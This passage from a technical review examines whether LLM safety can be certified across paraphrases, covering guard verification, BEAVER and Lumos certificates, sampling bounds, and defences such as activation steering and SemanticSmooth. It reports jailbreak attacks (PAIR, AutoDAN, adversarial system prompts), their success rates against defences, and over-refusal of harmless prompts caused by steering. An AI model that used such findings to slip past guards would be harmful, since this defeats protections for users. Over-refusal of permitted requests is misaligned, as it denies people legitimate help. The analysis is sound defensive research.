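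To reduce such empty space, Kezins and colleagues first rotate the axes to fit the data, as Casadio and colleagues did with sentence vectors. They rotate the weights in the same way, so the scores don't change. In the example, the three vectors lie on a straight line, so the rotated box shrinks to the line segment between wordings 1 and 3. Its lowest score is 0.57, and the box passes. Real vectors never line up this neatly, so rotation removes only some of the empty space.

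### Does a failing box reveal a safety hole?

Kezins and colleagues trained three guards, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and built boxes from 10,000 toxic exchanges in the public ToxiGen dataset. They tried a single box around all the exchanges and several smaller boxes around clusters of similar ones. For every guard, both versions contained a point that the guard would label harmless, so they conclude that all three guards have "safety holes".

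The worst corner is weak evidence for that conclusion. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that they can't turn it back into text, which is an instance of the embedding gap. In many dimensions, the corner is also likely to be far from any real text. Suppose the score depends equally on 100 uncorrelated coordinates, each contributing a standard deviation of one point, and the box extends four standard deviations either side of the mean in each coordinate. The score's standard deviation is then 10 points, but the worst corner scores 400 points below the mean. That is 40 standard deviations below the average score, where even a very good guard could fail.

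Some points in the box should also get a low score. In a separate test of the single box for GPT-2, at least 44 of 100 harmless exchanges fell inside it. The GPT-2 guard correctly labelled 75 of 100 harmless test exchanges as harmless. If both tests used the same exchanges, at least 19 of the correctly labelled ones were inside the box, and each would count as a failure of the box. To pass the check, a GPT-2 guard would have to flag every harmless exchange in the box.

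Some of the toxic exchanges that Kezins and colleagues used to build the boxes already scored below the guards' thresholds, which is better evidence than the corners. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT (threshold 0.48), 0.002 for GPT-2 (threshold 0.37) and 0.003 for Llama (threshold 0.80). These are real texts that the guards missed, although some of the labels are open to dispute. One published example pairs a list of sexist statements with a reply about local news, so the right label depends on whether the guard is supposed to judge the user's text or the reply.

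But a single box contains every exchange that went into it, so it fails if the guard misses even one of them. We can therefore predict the result by running the guard on the 10,000 exchanges, without calculating any corners. The smaller boxes may leave out unusual exchanges, so their failures could come from missed exchanges or from empty corners. It would be more informative to build boxes only from exchanges that the guard flags.

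### What a passing box would prove

If a box passed, the guard would provably flag every text whose vector lies inside it. But to check whether a new paraphrase's vector is in the box, we would have to run the paraphrase through the transformer, and the head could then score it directly. We would learn something new about untested paraphrases from the certificate only if we could also prove that their vectors fall in the box. Kezins and colleagues don't attempt this, because their proof leaves out the transformer.

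They built boxes from 9,900 toxic exchanges and measured how many of the remaining 100 fell inside. The single box contained 83% of these unseen exchanges for GPT-2 but 23% for Llama. Several smaller boxes contained about 61% for GPT-2 and at most 28% for Llama. So even if Llama's boxes had passed, the proof would have covered fewer than a third of the unseen exchanges.

Much of Llama's low figure may be due to its number of coordinates, although Kezins and colleagues attribute it to the way the model spreads harmful texts over a wide area. On any one coordinate, a new text has a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside the range of the 9,900 earlier ones. The standard version of GPT-2 has 768 coordinates and Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096. If the coordinates were independent, a new text would be inside the box with probability 0.86 for GPT-2 and 0.44 for Llama. Fitting the axes to the same 9,900 exchanges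 probably lowers these probabilities further, especially for Llama.

These exchanges also express many different toxic ideas, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a box around the paraphrases of one request would contain a larger or smaller share of new paraphrases.

### Replacing the box with a mixture

All points in a box count equally, including corners far from any text's vector. Kezins and colleagues therefore also describe the harmful vectors with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions. Each component c has a weight π_c, a mean μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ_c, which describes how the coordinates vary together.

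The head's value z = w · h + b is then also normally distributed within each component, with mean m_c = w · μ_c + b and variance s_c² = wᵀΣ_c w. The probability that a random point from the mixture scores above τ is

coverage = Σ π_c × [1 − Φ((ln(τ / (1 − τ)) − m_c) / s_c)],

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In the two-dimensional example, the three wordings have an average z of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.6. With one component and τ = 0.5, the coverage is 1 − Φ(−1.5), or about 93%. The missing 7% consists of points that the fitted curve allows, since the guard flags all three real wordings.

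The researchers calculated coverage at two thresholds. The standard threshold best balances detection against false alarms on a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless exchanges. The low threshold is the lowest score of any harmful exchange in that set, so it catches all of them.

| Guard | Coverage: standard / low threshold | Harmful test exchanges flagged: standard / low | Harmless test exchanges flagged: standard / low |
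|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% / 98% | 85% / 100% | 25% / 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% / 80% | 100% / 100% | 3% / 3% |
| BERT | 55% / 100% | 86% / 100% | 6% / 59% |

The two thresholds are the same for Llama. BERT's coverage rises to 100% at the low threshold, but the guard then flags 59% of harmless exchanges.

The coverage doesn't match the guards' behaviour on real text very well. At the standard threshold, BERT flagged 86 of the 100 harmful test exchanges, but its coverage under the mixture is 55%. Llama flagged all 100, but its coverage is 80%. Random variation in a sample of 100 is unlikely to explain gaps this large. The researchers chose the thresholds using the test set, so the thresholds may suit it unusually well. The mixtures may also describe the vectors badly. For Llama, the researchers had too few exchanges to fit several components with full covariance matrices, so they ignored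 correlations between coordinates.

The formula is exact for the mixture, so the coverage guarantee holds for points drawn from the mixture. It extends to harmful texts only if they follow the same distribution, which the proof does not establish.

### BEAVER's certificate for a distribution of prompts

The second route avoids this difficulty by sampling actual prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues draw n independent prompts from a distribution D and run BEAVER on each prompt x to get bounds that are certain to contain its harm probability p(x). They count a prompt as provably risky if its bounds show that p(x) is above 0.1. A Clopper-Pearson interval on that count then bounds the share of D that BEAVER would find provably risky.

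The certificate's verdict on each prompt is certain, given the model's probabilities and the judge, but its statement about D holds with 95% confidence because it depends on which prompts the researchers happened to draw.

For each task, they applied this to the same 300 pairs of a request and an adversarial system prompt as before. They generated the system prompts from a persona that presents the request as legitimate. After each sentence of the persona, they inserted each of 20 to 32 short instructions with a probability of 5%. This produced 10,000 combinations for privacy, 4,096 for insecure code and 5,000 for toxicity. The table gives the 95% intervals for the share of provably risky prompts.

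| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2–56.8% | 29.0–40.0% | 13.8–22.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.6–54.1% | 33.4–44.8% | 90.3–96.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.2–59.7% | 34.4–45.8% | 83.0–90.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 46.5–58.1% | 27.1–37.9% | 25.8–36.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.5–56.1% | 45.9–57.4% | 89.5–95.6% |

On the privacy task, at least 42% of the prompts are risky for each of the five models. The paper's introduction wrongly applies this figure to all three tasks. The lower ends of the confidence intervals fall to 27.1% for insecure code and 13.8% for toxicity. Each interval has its own 5% chance of error. To cover all five models at once with 95% confidence, we can use the 99% intervals, which lower the privacy figure to 40.8%.

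The lower end of an interval is also a valid lower bound on the true share of risky prompts, because BEAVER never labels a safe prompt risky, but the upper end isn't a valid upper bound, because undecided prompts count as not risky. For Llama-3.3-70B on insecure code, 120 of the 300 prompts were undecided, so up to 275 could be risky.

To certify safety, a tester would count the prompts that are provably safe. For Qwen3-4B on privacy, BEAVER decided all 300 cases and found 147 safe, so between 43.2% and 54.8% of the distribution meets the lenient standard of p(x) ≤ 0.1. This result has the form of a distributional robustness certificate, but it does not cover about half of the prompts.

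None of these figures covers paraphrases, because the requests stay the same while the system prompts vary. The method would work equally well if D were a distribution over rewordings. If D is finite, a tester may be able to check every prompt instead of sampling. Wadhwa and colleagues verified 300 prompts in under 25 minutes on one GPU (two GPUs for the largest model), and at that rate all 10,000 privacy prompts would take about 14 hours.

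### How Lumos specifies a distribution

A certificate of this kind needs an exact description of D, and *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for writing such descriptions. A Lumos program represents the possible prompts as a graph. Each node holds a piece of text, such as a question or an instruction, and edges connect related nodes. The program draws nodes at random according to weights that the programmer chooses, inserts their text into a template and sends the resulting prompt to the model. A judge labels the response, and after n independent runs the program computes a confidence interval.

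One of their examples tests whether a model stays safe throughout a conversation. It uses a graph whose nodes are harmful questions and whose edges connect questions with similar meanings. The program picks a question at random, then one of its neighbours, then a neighbour of that one, and asks the model all three in order. The run counts as safe only if all three responses are safe.

The same approach could describe wordings of the request for a fake doctor's note. The template would be "Could you ___ a ___ so that I can ___ tomorrow?", with three options for each gap:

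- write, forge or make up
- fake doctor's note, fake sick note or fake medical certificate
- skip work, miss my shift or stay at home

This gives 27 prompts. If "write" has a weight of 3 and the other two verbs each have a weight of 1, 60% of the sampled prompts use "write". Anyone who reads the program can see which wordings the certificate covers and how much each one counts.

A template can't produce free rewordings, but a Lumos program can call a language model to rewrite each prompt. The distribution is then whatever the rewriter produces. Chaudhary and colleagues note that Lumos can't guarantee that a rewriter's output is correct, so the program's author has to check that each rewording keeps the intent. The rewriter and the judge must also behave the same way on every run and keep no memory of earlier runs. Otherwise the draws wouldn't be independent, and the confidence interval wouldn't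 be valid.

### What Lumos found

Chaudhary and colleagues tested two models on driving scenes, with 200 scenes per setting. When Qwen2-VL was asked whether a right turn was possible on a clear road, the 95% interval for its accuracy was 78–88% in clear weather but only 3–10% in heavy rain. On questions about whether to stop, heavy rain raised the interval from 49–61% to 79–90%. Each certificate applies only to the distribution its author specified, and a change that might seem minor can reverse the result.

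They also combined Lumos with BEAVER to measure leaks of email addresses. For each of ten requests, they drew 50 adversarial prefixes and used BEAVER to bound the probability that the model wouldn't leak an address. They then applied the empirical Bernstein method, which gives a confidence interval for the average of values between 0 and 1. Averaged over the ten requests, the probability of a leak was between 0.24 and 0.48 for Qwen3-4B and between 0.10 and 0.61 for Llama-3.2-3B.

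Chaudhary and colleagues state the lower figure for Qwen3-4B with 95% confidence, but that level applies to each request separately. The probability that all ten intervals hold at once is only guaranteed to be at least 50%, though it is likely to be much higher.

When they instead took one response per prompt, the interval for the probability of a leak was 0.01 to 0.06 for both models. They explain that this test used the models' default sampling settings, while BEAVER considers all possible responses. If the judge was the same, the sampling settings must have made leaks much rarer, because one random response per prompt still gives the right harm rate on average. So a certificate for a distribution of prompts depends on the same settings as p(x) does.

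### How much can 300 random paraphrases prove?

Now let D be a distribution over paraphrases of one harmful request, and let η again be the share on which the model fails to be ε-safe. If a tester draws 300 paraphrases and the model fails on none of them, the upper limit on η with 95% confidence is the solution of

(1 − η)³⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which is 0.0099, or just under 1%. This one-sided form of the Clopper-Pearson bound uses the whole 5% error allowance for the upper end. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses it to bound the share of attacks that a guard misses. The two-sided interval would give 1.2%, and a tester would need 368 paraphrases to get it down to 1%.

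A 1% limit on the share of paraphrases that fail still allows 10,000 failures in a million. To lower the limit to one in a million, a tester would need to try about three million random paraphrases without a failure. Doubling the sample only halves the limit, so sampling can't come close to certifying worst-case robustness for a large neighbourhood.

The calculation also assumes that the tester knows whether the model fails on each paraphrase. With ε = 0.0001 and no access to the model's probabilities, deciding this for one paraphrase takes many responses. If the tester allows a total error of 5%, half for the choice of paraphrases and half for the verdicts, the test needs 368 paraphrases and about 96,000 responses to each. All of these responses, about 35 million in total, must be harmless.

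A design that needs less sampling takes one response to each of about 30,000 random paraphrases. If all the responses are harmless, the average harm probability over D is at most 0.0001 with 95% confidence. This is a weaker claim, since by Markov's inequality up to 1% of the paraphrases could still have a harm probability of 0.01 or more. But it may be enough for a developer to estimate how much harm ordinary users will cause.

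Even these numbers are too low if the draws aren't independent. A test with five paraphrases of each of 60 requests has 300 prompts, but failures tend to cluster in certain requests, as Heverin found. If all five paraphrases of a request always passed or failed together, the test would be equivalent to only 60 draws, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be 4.9%. That limit would also apply only to the mix of requests as a whole, so one request could still fail in most of its wordings. To set a 1% limit for each request separately, the tester needs 299 paraphrases of each.

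Choosing among several candidates after seeing their results requires more tests of each one. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* divides the allowed error by the number of candidates. With 20 versions of a guard, each would need about 597 attacks without a miss, instead of 299, for the same 1% limit. A developer who retrains a model on the paraphrases it failed can't reuse them as a random sample and needs to draw new ones.

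### Why attackers aren't bound by the distribution

All of these guarantees assume that future prompts are drawn from D, but an attacker has no reason to limit themselves to that. If 1% of the paraphrases in D fail, even someone who only samples from D will find a failure after 100 attempts on average, and has a 95% chance of finding one within 300. Someone who uses the model's responses to choose the next prompt, as PAIR does, may need far fewer.

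We can say how far a guarantee stretches when prompts come from a different distribution A. If A never makes any prompt more than c times as likely as D does, then

failing share under A ≤ c × failing share under D.

For c = 10, a limit of 1% becomes 10%, and for c = 100 it becomes 100%, which is useless. An attacker who has found one failing paraphrase and always uses it can make c very large. c is infinite if D never produces that paraphrase, for example because it is in a language the generator doesn't use.

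Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, bound the error rate of safety judges by combining the judge's error on its training data with a penalty for the complexity of its fine-tuning. They state explicitly that the bound requires later prompts and responses to come from the same distribution as the training data. That distribution may include adversarial prompts, but if it changes after certification, the bound no longer applies and a new one is needed.

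*Lumos* overstates its case when it calls statistical certification the strongest attainable guarantee for deployed systems, because erase-and-check gives a worst-case guarantee, though only for short suffixes. Statistical certification may well be the strongest guarantee currently available for free paraphrases, because nobody has a comparable worst-case method for them.

A tester could generate the sample with an attack program, so that D is the distribution of that program's prompts. The certificate would then bound the program's success rate against the tested model, but a better attack program could still succeed more often.

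### What a distributional certificate is good for

Lower bounds on risk are much more reliable against attackers than upper bounds. If at least 42% of the prompts in a distribution are risky, anyone who can sample from it can find a risky prompt within a few tries, and a cleverer search can only make this easier. So the privacy results from Wadhwa and colleagues are informative about attackers who can set the system prompt, even though a result of 0% wouldn't have ruled out a successful attack.

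Upper bounds are useful when nobody is searching for harmful responses, for example to estimate how often ordinary users of a product will see one. The sampled wordings then have to resemble what users type, so a distribution based on real queries would be more convincing than one from a paraphrase generator. *C-SafeGen* (2026) provides a bound that could serve this purpose. It bounds the risk of unsafe output from a language model together with its guardrails, and the bound holds with a stated probability. The method can also identify which configurations keep that risk below a chosen level.

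Distributional certificates also allow fair comparisons between models when developers use the same program to specify D, the same judge and the same settings. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that developers publish the certified share of risky prompts with a model's weights, so that others can recompute it for the prompts they expect to serve. When a model fails, the developer can examine the prompts in the sample that caused the failure.

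### Has anyone certified safety on every paraphrase?

None of the studies discussed here certifies an aligned generative model as ε-safe on every paraphrase of a request. Kezins and colleagues verify part of a guard, and every configuration of boxes they tried failed. *Guarding the Meaning* measures whether guard models give consistent verdicts on generated paraphrases, but proves nothing about other paraphrases. BEAVER can certify a generative model, but only on listed or sampled prompts.

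Existing tools could come closest to such a certificate by proving safety for a small, fully specified set of wordings. BEAVER takes about two minutes per prompt, so it could check all 27 wordings from the template in about an hour. If it found every one safe, the model would have worst-case robustness over those 27 wordings, with no sampling error.

Even that might fail with current methods, because refusals are hard to certify and BEAVER's 32-token limit is too short for most doctor's notes. A proof for the 27 wordings also wouldn't cover "I want tomorrow off. Make up a sick note that looks as if a doctor signed it", which doesn't fit the template.

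## Can safety be made consistent across paraphrases?

Developers can try to make safety carry over to free rewordings more often, even without a proof that it will. Some researchers train guard models to give paraphrases the same score. Others steer a model's internal vectors towards refusal, take a vote among its responses to rewrites of each prompt, or train it so that small changes to its parameters don't undo its safety training.

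### Training a guard to score paraphrases alike

*Guarding the Meaning* tests guard models that read a prompt and a response and score the response from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). The study rewords the responses instead of the prompts. Its results still matter for prompts, because a guard that detected every harmful response would protect a product however a request was worded.

Current guards are far from consistent across paraphrases. One scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41, which is below the threshold of 0.5. The prompt also affects the score, although the guards are instructed to judge only the response. LLaMA Guard 3 8B gave "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" an average score of 0.98, but a score below 0.04 after at least one prompt.

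To build sets of paraphrases, the researchers had a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, rephrase responses and check whether each new version kept the meaning. They report that the check is over 90% precise, but it reaches this only when Qwen is required to be at least 98% confident. On 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, 92% of the pairs accepted under this requirement were close paraphrases, but Qwen found only 6.5% of the true paraphrases. Without the requirement, only 64% of the accepted pairs were close paraphrases. One published pair is "Don't let anyone in" and "Prevent any unauthorized access", which differ on whether authorised people may enter.

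A label flip occurs when at least one paraphrase scores on the other side of 0.5 from the original. The flip rate is the share of original responses with a flip, calculated separately for responses the guard scored as clearly unsafe (up to 0.25), ambiguous, or clearly safe (0.75 and above). Before training, the flip rates of six guards were 36–75% for clearly unsafe responses, 24–83% for ambiguous ones, and below 1% for clearly safe ones. Some of the high rates, such as 75.00% and 60.00%, are simple fractions, which suggests they come from only a few responses.

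The training gives all the paraphrases in a set one target score, which it calculates as follows:

1. Convert each score to log-odds.
2. Find the quartiles Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃ of the log-odds, and compute the skew, (Q₁ + Q₃ − 2Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁).
3. If the skew is clearly positive, set the target at the 25th percentile of the scores. If it is clearly negative, use the 75th percentile, and otherwise use roughly the 40th.

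The guard then learns to reduce the average distance between its scores and the target.

Suppose a guard scores five wordings of a reply containing a fake doctor's note at 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.85 and 0.95. The log-odds are −1.39, −0.85, −0.41, 1.73 and 2.94. Their quartiles are −0.85, −0.41 and 1.73, so the skew is 0.66 and the target is 0.30. The average distance from the target is (0.10 + 0 + 0.10 + 0.55 + 0.65) / 5 = 0.28. Most of this comes from the two high scores, which training pushes down. If the target were the mean, 0.54, the guard would learn to pass all five wordings.

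### Why a consistent guard can still be wrong

Now suppose the scores for the same harmful reply are 0.05, 0.15, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. The skew is −0.66, so the target is 0.70. Before training, the guard caught two of the five wordings. A guard that learns the target perfectly scores all five at 0.70 and catches none of them. The mean, 0.46, would have been a safer target here. Because the training uses no human labels, nothing in it checks whether most of the scores are on the right side of 0.5.

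The table shows each guard's flip rate, averaged over the three groups of responses, and its accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of responses with human safety labels.

| Guard | Average flip rate: before / after | Accuracy: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 3 8B | 44.5% / 24.7% | 72.5% / 74.5% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 1B | 50.9% / 18.2% | 68.7% / 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.9% / 9.1% | 80.8% / 82.9% |
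| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 28.4% / 15.2% | 79.9% / 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% / 15.7% | 47.7% / 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% / 6.5% | 48.0% / 49.1% |

After training, ShieldGemma 2B has the lowest flip rate of the six guards, but its accuracy is close to chance. Accuracy improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points across the guards; the 2.5% in the paper's abstract is a relative increase. Using the mean as the target made ambiguous responses flip less often, but accuracy fell because the guards became more likely to classify any response as safe.

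The flip rates may exaggerate the improvement, because training changes which responses fall into each group. For example, in the paper, temperature scaling cut the flip rate for ShieldGemma's ambiguous responses from 50% to 3% just by moving responses between groups. Temperature scaling can't add or remove a flip, because it divides a guard's log-odds by a constant, which can't move a score across 0.5.

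The training carried over only partly to styles that were absent from the training data, such as legal language and pirate talk. For clearly unsafe responses, flip rates fell for all six guards, from a range of 20–85% to 17–37%. For clearly safe responses, they rose for three of the six, including from 18.9% to 26.9% for the larger Granite Guardian.

### Does a repair spread to nearby prompts?

Activation steering acts on the model itself. As the model runs, the method changes its internal vectors, usually by adding a direction associated with refusal. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, measured how far such repairs spread. They collected 50 prompts for each of eight models to which that model had given detailed harmful help. Another language model, Mistral Large, then wrote 29 neighbours of each prompt:

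- 19 harmful variants, made up of ten paraphrases, two translations (French and Spanish), three versions with different punctuation, three with spelling or grammar mistakes and one with inverted capitals
- five harmless prompts with the same structure
- five harmless prompts that reuse the harmful words

The request for a wizard's note would be a harmless neighbour with the same structure as the request for a fake doctor's note, and "How do employers spot a fake doctor's note?" would be a harmless neighbour that reuses its words.

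The correction score is the percentage of harmful prompts (the original and its 19 variants) that the model refuses. The preservation score is the percentage of the ten harmless neighbours that the model doesn't refuse. A perfect repair would score 100 on both.

Canesse and colleagues compared four steering methods. AST adds the refusal direction for every prompt, while CAST adds it only when a prompt's vectors resemble those of known harmful prompts. AlphaSteer learns a correction that should be close to zero for harmless prompts. AdaSteer adjusts the strength for each prompt and uses a second direction to counteract unnecessary refusals. The table gives the correction score followed by the preservation score.

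| Model | No steering | AlphaSteer | AdaSteer | CAST | AST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 92.5 / 94.2 | 87.9 / 84.4 | 82.5 / 82.4 | 95.6 / 66.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 89.9 / 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 88.4 / 47.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 | 58.5 / 76.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 |
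| Llama-4-Scout | 18.0 / 98.6 | 79.7 / 74.8 | 73.6 / 84.2 | 44.6 / 94.6 | 62.5 / 94.5 |

Even without steering, Qwen2.5-3B refused about 8 of the 19 variants of a prompt it had answered. A failure on one wording therefore doesn't mean the model fails on every wording.

Every method made the models refuse many more of the harmful variants, but the share of harmless neighbours they also refused varied widely. With AlphaSteer, Qwen2.5-3B refused 92.5% of harmful prompts and only 5.8% of harmless neighbours. The same method made Llama-3.1-8B refuse 26% of harmless neighbours, mostly ones with the same structure as the harmful prompt. AST made Gemma-3-4B refuse 72% of harmless neighbours.

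A general ability test can miss this damage. CAST lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by only 0.07 points but lowered the preservation score by 26.3.

CAST, AlphaSteer and AdaSteer were each fitted to about 1,500 harmful prompts per model, separate from the test prompts, and AST learned its direction from harmless prompts with refusing and complying endings. The experiment therefore measures how well a general repair works around new failures. It doesn't test a repair fitted to a single prompt, which might carry over to that prompt's paraphrases much less.

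Some of the methods were also trained on variants made by the same procedure as the test variants, which could make the test too easy. To check whether the choice of generator mattered, Canesse and colleagues had GPT-4o write new neighbourhoods. Averaged over the first four models in the table, each method's correction score changed by at most 2.1 points, although CAST's preservation score fell by 6.4.

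The averages don't show how well the repairs handle paraphrases specifically. A correction score of 92.5 means the model failed, on average, to refuse 1.5 of the 20 harmful prompts. If all of these were paraphrases, the refusal rate on paraphrases would be 85%. Depending on how the failures cluster, the share of neighbourhoods with at least one failure could range from 7.5% to 100%, so the scores are little help in judging worst-case robustness.

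### Voting over rewrites of the prompt

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) proposed SemanticSmooth, which keeps SmoothLLM's majority vote but rewrites the prompt instead of randomly changing its characters. The system makes ten new versions of each prompt and refuses or answers according to the vote.

The seven kinds of rewrite are correcting spelling, changing verbs to the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating, summarising, paraphrasing and reformatting. A small network learns which kinds to use for each prompt. It tends to select summarising and reformatting for attacks, and lighter changes for ordinary requests.

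In principle, this directly addresses robustness to wording. Let a(x) be the probability that a random rewrite of x gets a harmless response. Suppose that the distributions of rewrites for x and x′ are within δ of each other in total variation. Then

a(x′) ≥ a(x) − δ,

because each rewrite gets the same treatment whichever prompt it came from. If a(x) = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, then a(x′) is at least 0.8. With ten independent copies, and ties counting as refusals, the probability of a harmful majority is about 0.00015 for x and at most 0.0064 for x′.

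This would be a certificate for paraphrases if someone could bound δ, but Ji and colleagues don't try to. A rewriter that always reduced both prompts to the same plain request would make δ zero. Real rewriters often keep traces of the original wording, and an attacker may be able to choose wording that survives the rewriting.

Ji and colleagues tested two natural-language attacks, PAIR and AutoDAN, on 50 harmful requests. AutoDAN refines handwritten attacks with a genetic algorithm. The researchers first used prompts created against the undefended model, then ran the attacks against the defended system. The table gives the percentage of requests for which each attack succeeded.

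| Model and attack | Prompts made for the undefended model: no defence / SemanticSmooth | Attack run on the system itself: no defence / SemanticSmooth |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B, PAIR | 100 / 20 | 76 / 34 |
| Vicuna-13B, AutoDAN | 100 / 26 | 90 / 42 |
| Llama-2-7B, PAIR | 86 / 24 | 16 / 2 |
| Llama-2-7B, AutoDAN | 76 / 0 | 36 / 18 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, PAIR | 92 / 28 | 52 / 20 |

The defence helped in every case, but attacks that could query it still succeeded on up to 42% of requests. Neither attack was designed specifically to get past the rewriting step, so a specialised attack might succeed more often.

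Most of the protection seems to come from summarising. On Vicuna, the adaptive attacks succeeded on 38% and 46% of requests when all ten rewrites were summaries, but on 64% and 66% when they were paraphrases. A summary is more likely than a paraphrase to remove the persuasive text around a request. An ordinary rewording such as "Could you forge a medical certificate for my boss?" has little of this text, so the results may not apply to it.

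The rewriting also makes models worse at following instructions in ordinary use. The share of responses that satisfied detailed instructions fell by about two percentage points for GPT-3.5-turbo, but from 44.7% to 31.1% for Llama-2-7B. Some instructions depend on exact wording, which a rewrite can lose.

A later audit, *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), tested SmoothLLM, the older character-level method, against attacks that rely on meaning. The attacks' average success rate was 15.17% with SmoothLLM and 13.33% without it. This supports Ji and colleagues' reason for replacing character changes with rewrites, but it isn't evidence that rewrites work on newer models.

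### Training for a flatter safety loss

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, change the way that a model learns from pairs of safer and less safe responses. The training loss L(θ) measures how poorly a model with parameters θ favours the safer response. Their method, ShaPO, minimises

max L(θ + e) over all e with ‖e‖ ≤ ρ,

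which is the worst loss within a distance ρ of the current parameters. If this is low, small parameter changes can't do much damage to the safety training, and the loss is said to be flat around θ.

ShaPO perturbs only the 1% of neurons most closely associated with safety. At every fifth training step, it moves their parameters a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It then calculates the update that would reduce the loss from there and applies it to the original parameters.

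This protects against changes in parameters, which are only loosely related to changes in wording. Suppose one layer multiplies a vector h by a matrix W, and a rewording changes h to h + Δ. The output then changes by WΔ. Adding E = WΔhᵀ / ‖h‖² to W while keeping the original prompt would change the output by the same amount. The size of E is ‖WΔ‖ / ‖h‖. If this is smaller than ρ and E changes only the selected neurons, ShaPO's training accounts for it.

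But a real rewording changes the vectors of many tokens in many layers, and there may be no small parameter change that reproduces all of these changes. The loss is also an average over the training data, so it can stay low even when one prompt becomes much less safe.

Yang and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B on one safety dataset and tested it on four others. Averaged over both judges and all four test sets, the rate of unsafe responses was about 23% with DPO, a standard training method. It was 2.1% with Dr.DPO, a version of DPO that allows for errors in the training labels, and 1.4% and 0.7% with two versions of ShaPO. Most of the improvement over DPO therefore doesn't require flattening. Adding flattening to plain DPO lowered the rate only from about 23% to 20%.

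The four test sets contain other harmful requests, not rewordings of the training requests, so a model could become safer on them without becoming more consistent across paraphrases. The study's safety scores also improve when a model refuses harmful requests but don't count refusals of harmless ones, so they can't show whether ShaPO increases over-refusal.

### Coverage, cost and resistance to attack

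| Method | Unseen paraphrases | Over-refusal | Computing cost | An attacker who knows the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency training for guards | Mixed results on new styles of response | Unclear, since accuracy combines false alarms with missed harm | Brief training on one GPU, no extra cost in use | Outside the study's scope |
| Activation steering | 45–96% of harmful prompts refused | 4–72% of harmless neighbours refused | Fitting for each model, little extra cost in use | The neighbourhoods don't adapt to the repair |
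| SemanticSmooth | Tested on attacks, not plain rewordings | Scores on ordinary tasks fell by 2–14 points | Ten rewrites, ten responses and ten verdicts per prompt | Adaptive attacks succeeded on 2–42% of requests |
| ShaPO | Tested on other requests, not rewordings | Not measured by the safety tests | 1.3 to 2.2 times the training time of DPO, no extra cost in use | Tested on fixed prompts |

PatchBench provides the most direct evidence about reworded prompts, and SemanticSmooth about attackers who adapt. Neither study shows that a single defence is robust to both. A steered model that refuses 90% of generated variants could still fail quickly against someone who keeps rewriting a prompt until the model answers.

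A developer runs ShaPO or consistency training once, whereas SemanticSmooth multiplies the compute needed for every query. That may be acceptable for a service that handles a few high-risk requests, but it would be expensive for a general chatbot.

The remaining failure rates are far above a tolerance such as ε = 0.0001. The best result on harmful prompts came from AST on Qwen2.5-3B, where the model still failed to refuse 4.4% of them. Some of those responses may have been harmless, but if one in ten gave real help, the average harm rate would be 0.0044, which is 44 times ε. To get the failure rate down to 4.4%, AST also made the model refuse a third of the harmless neighbours.
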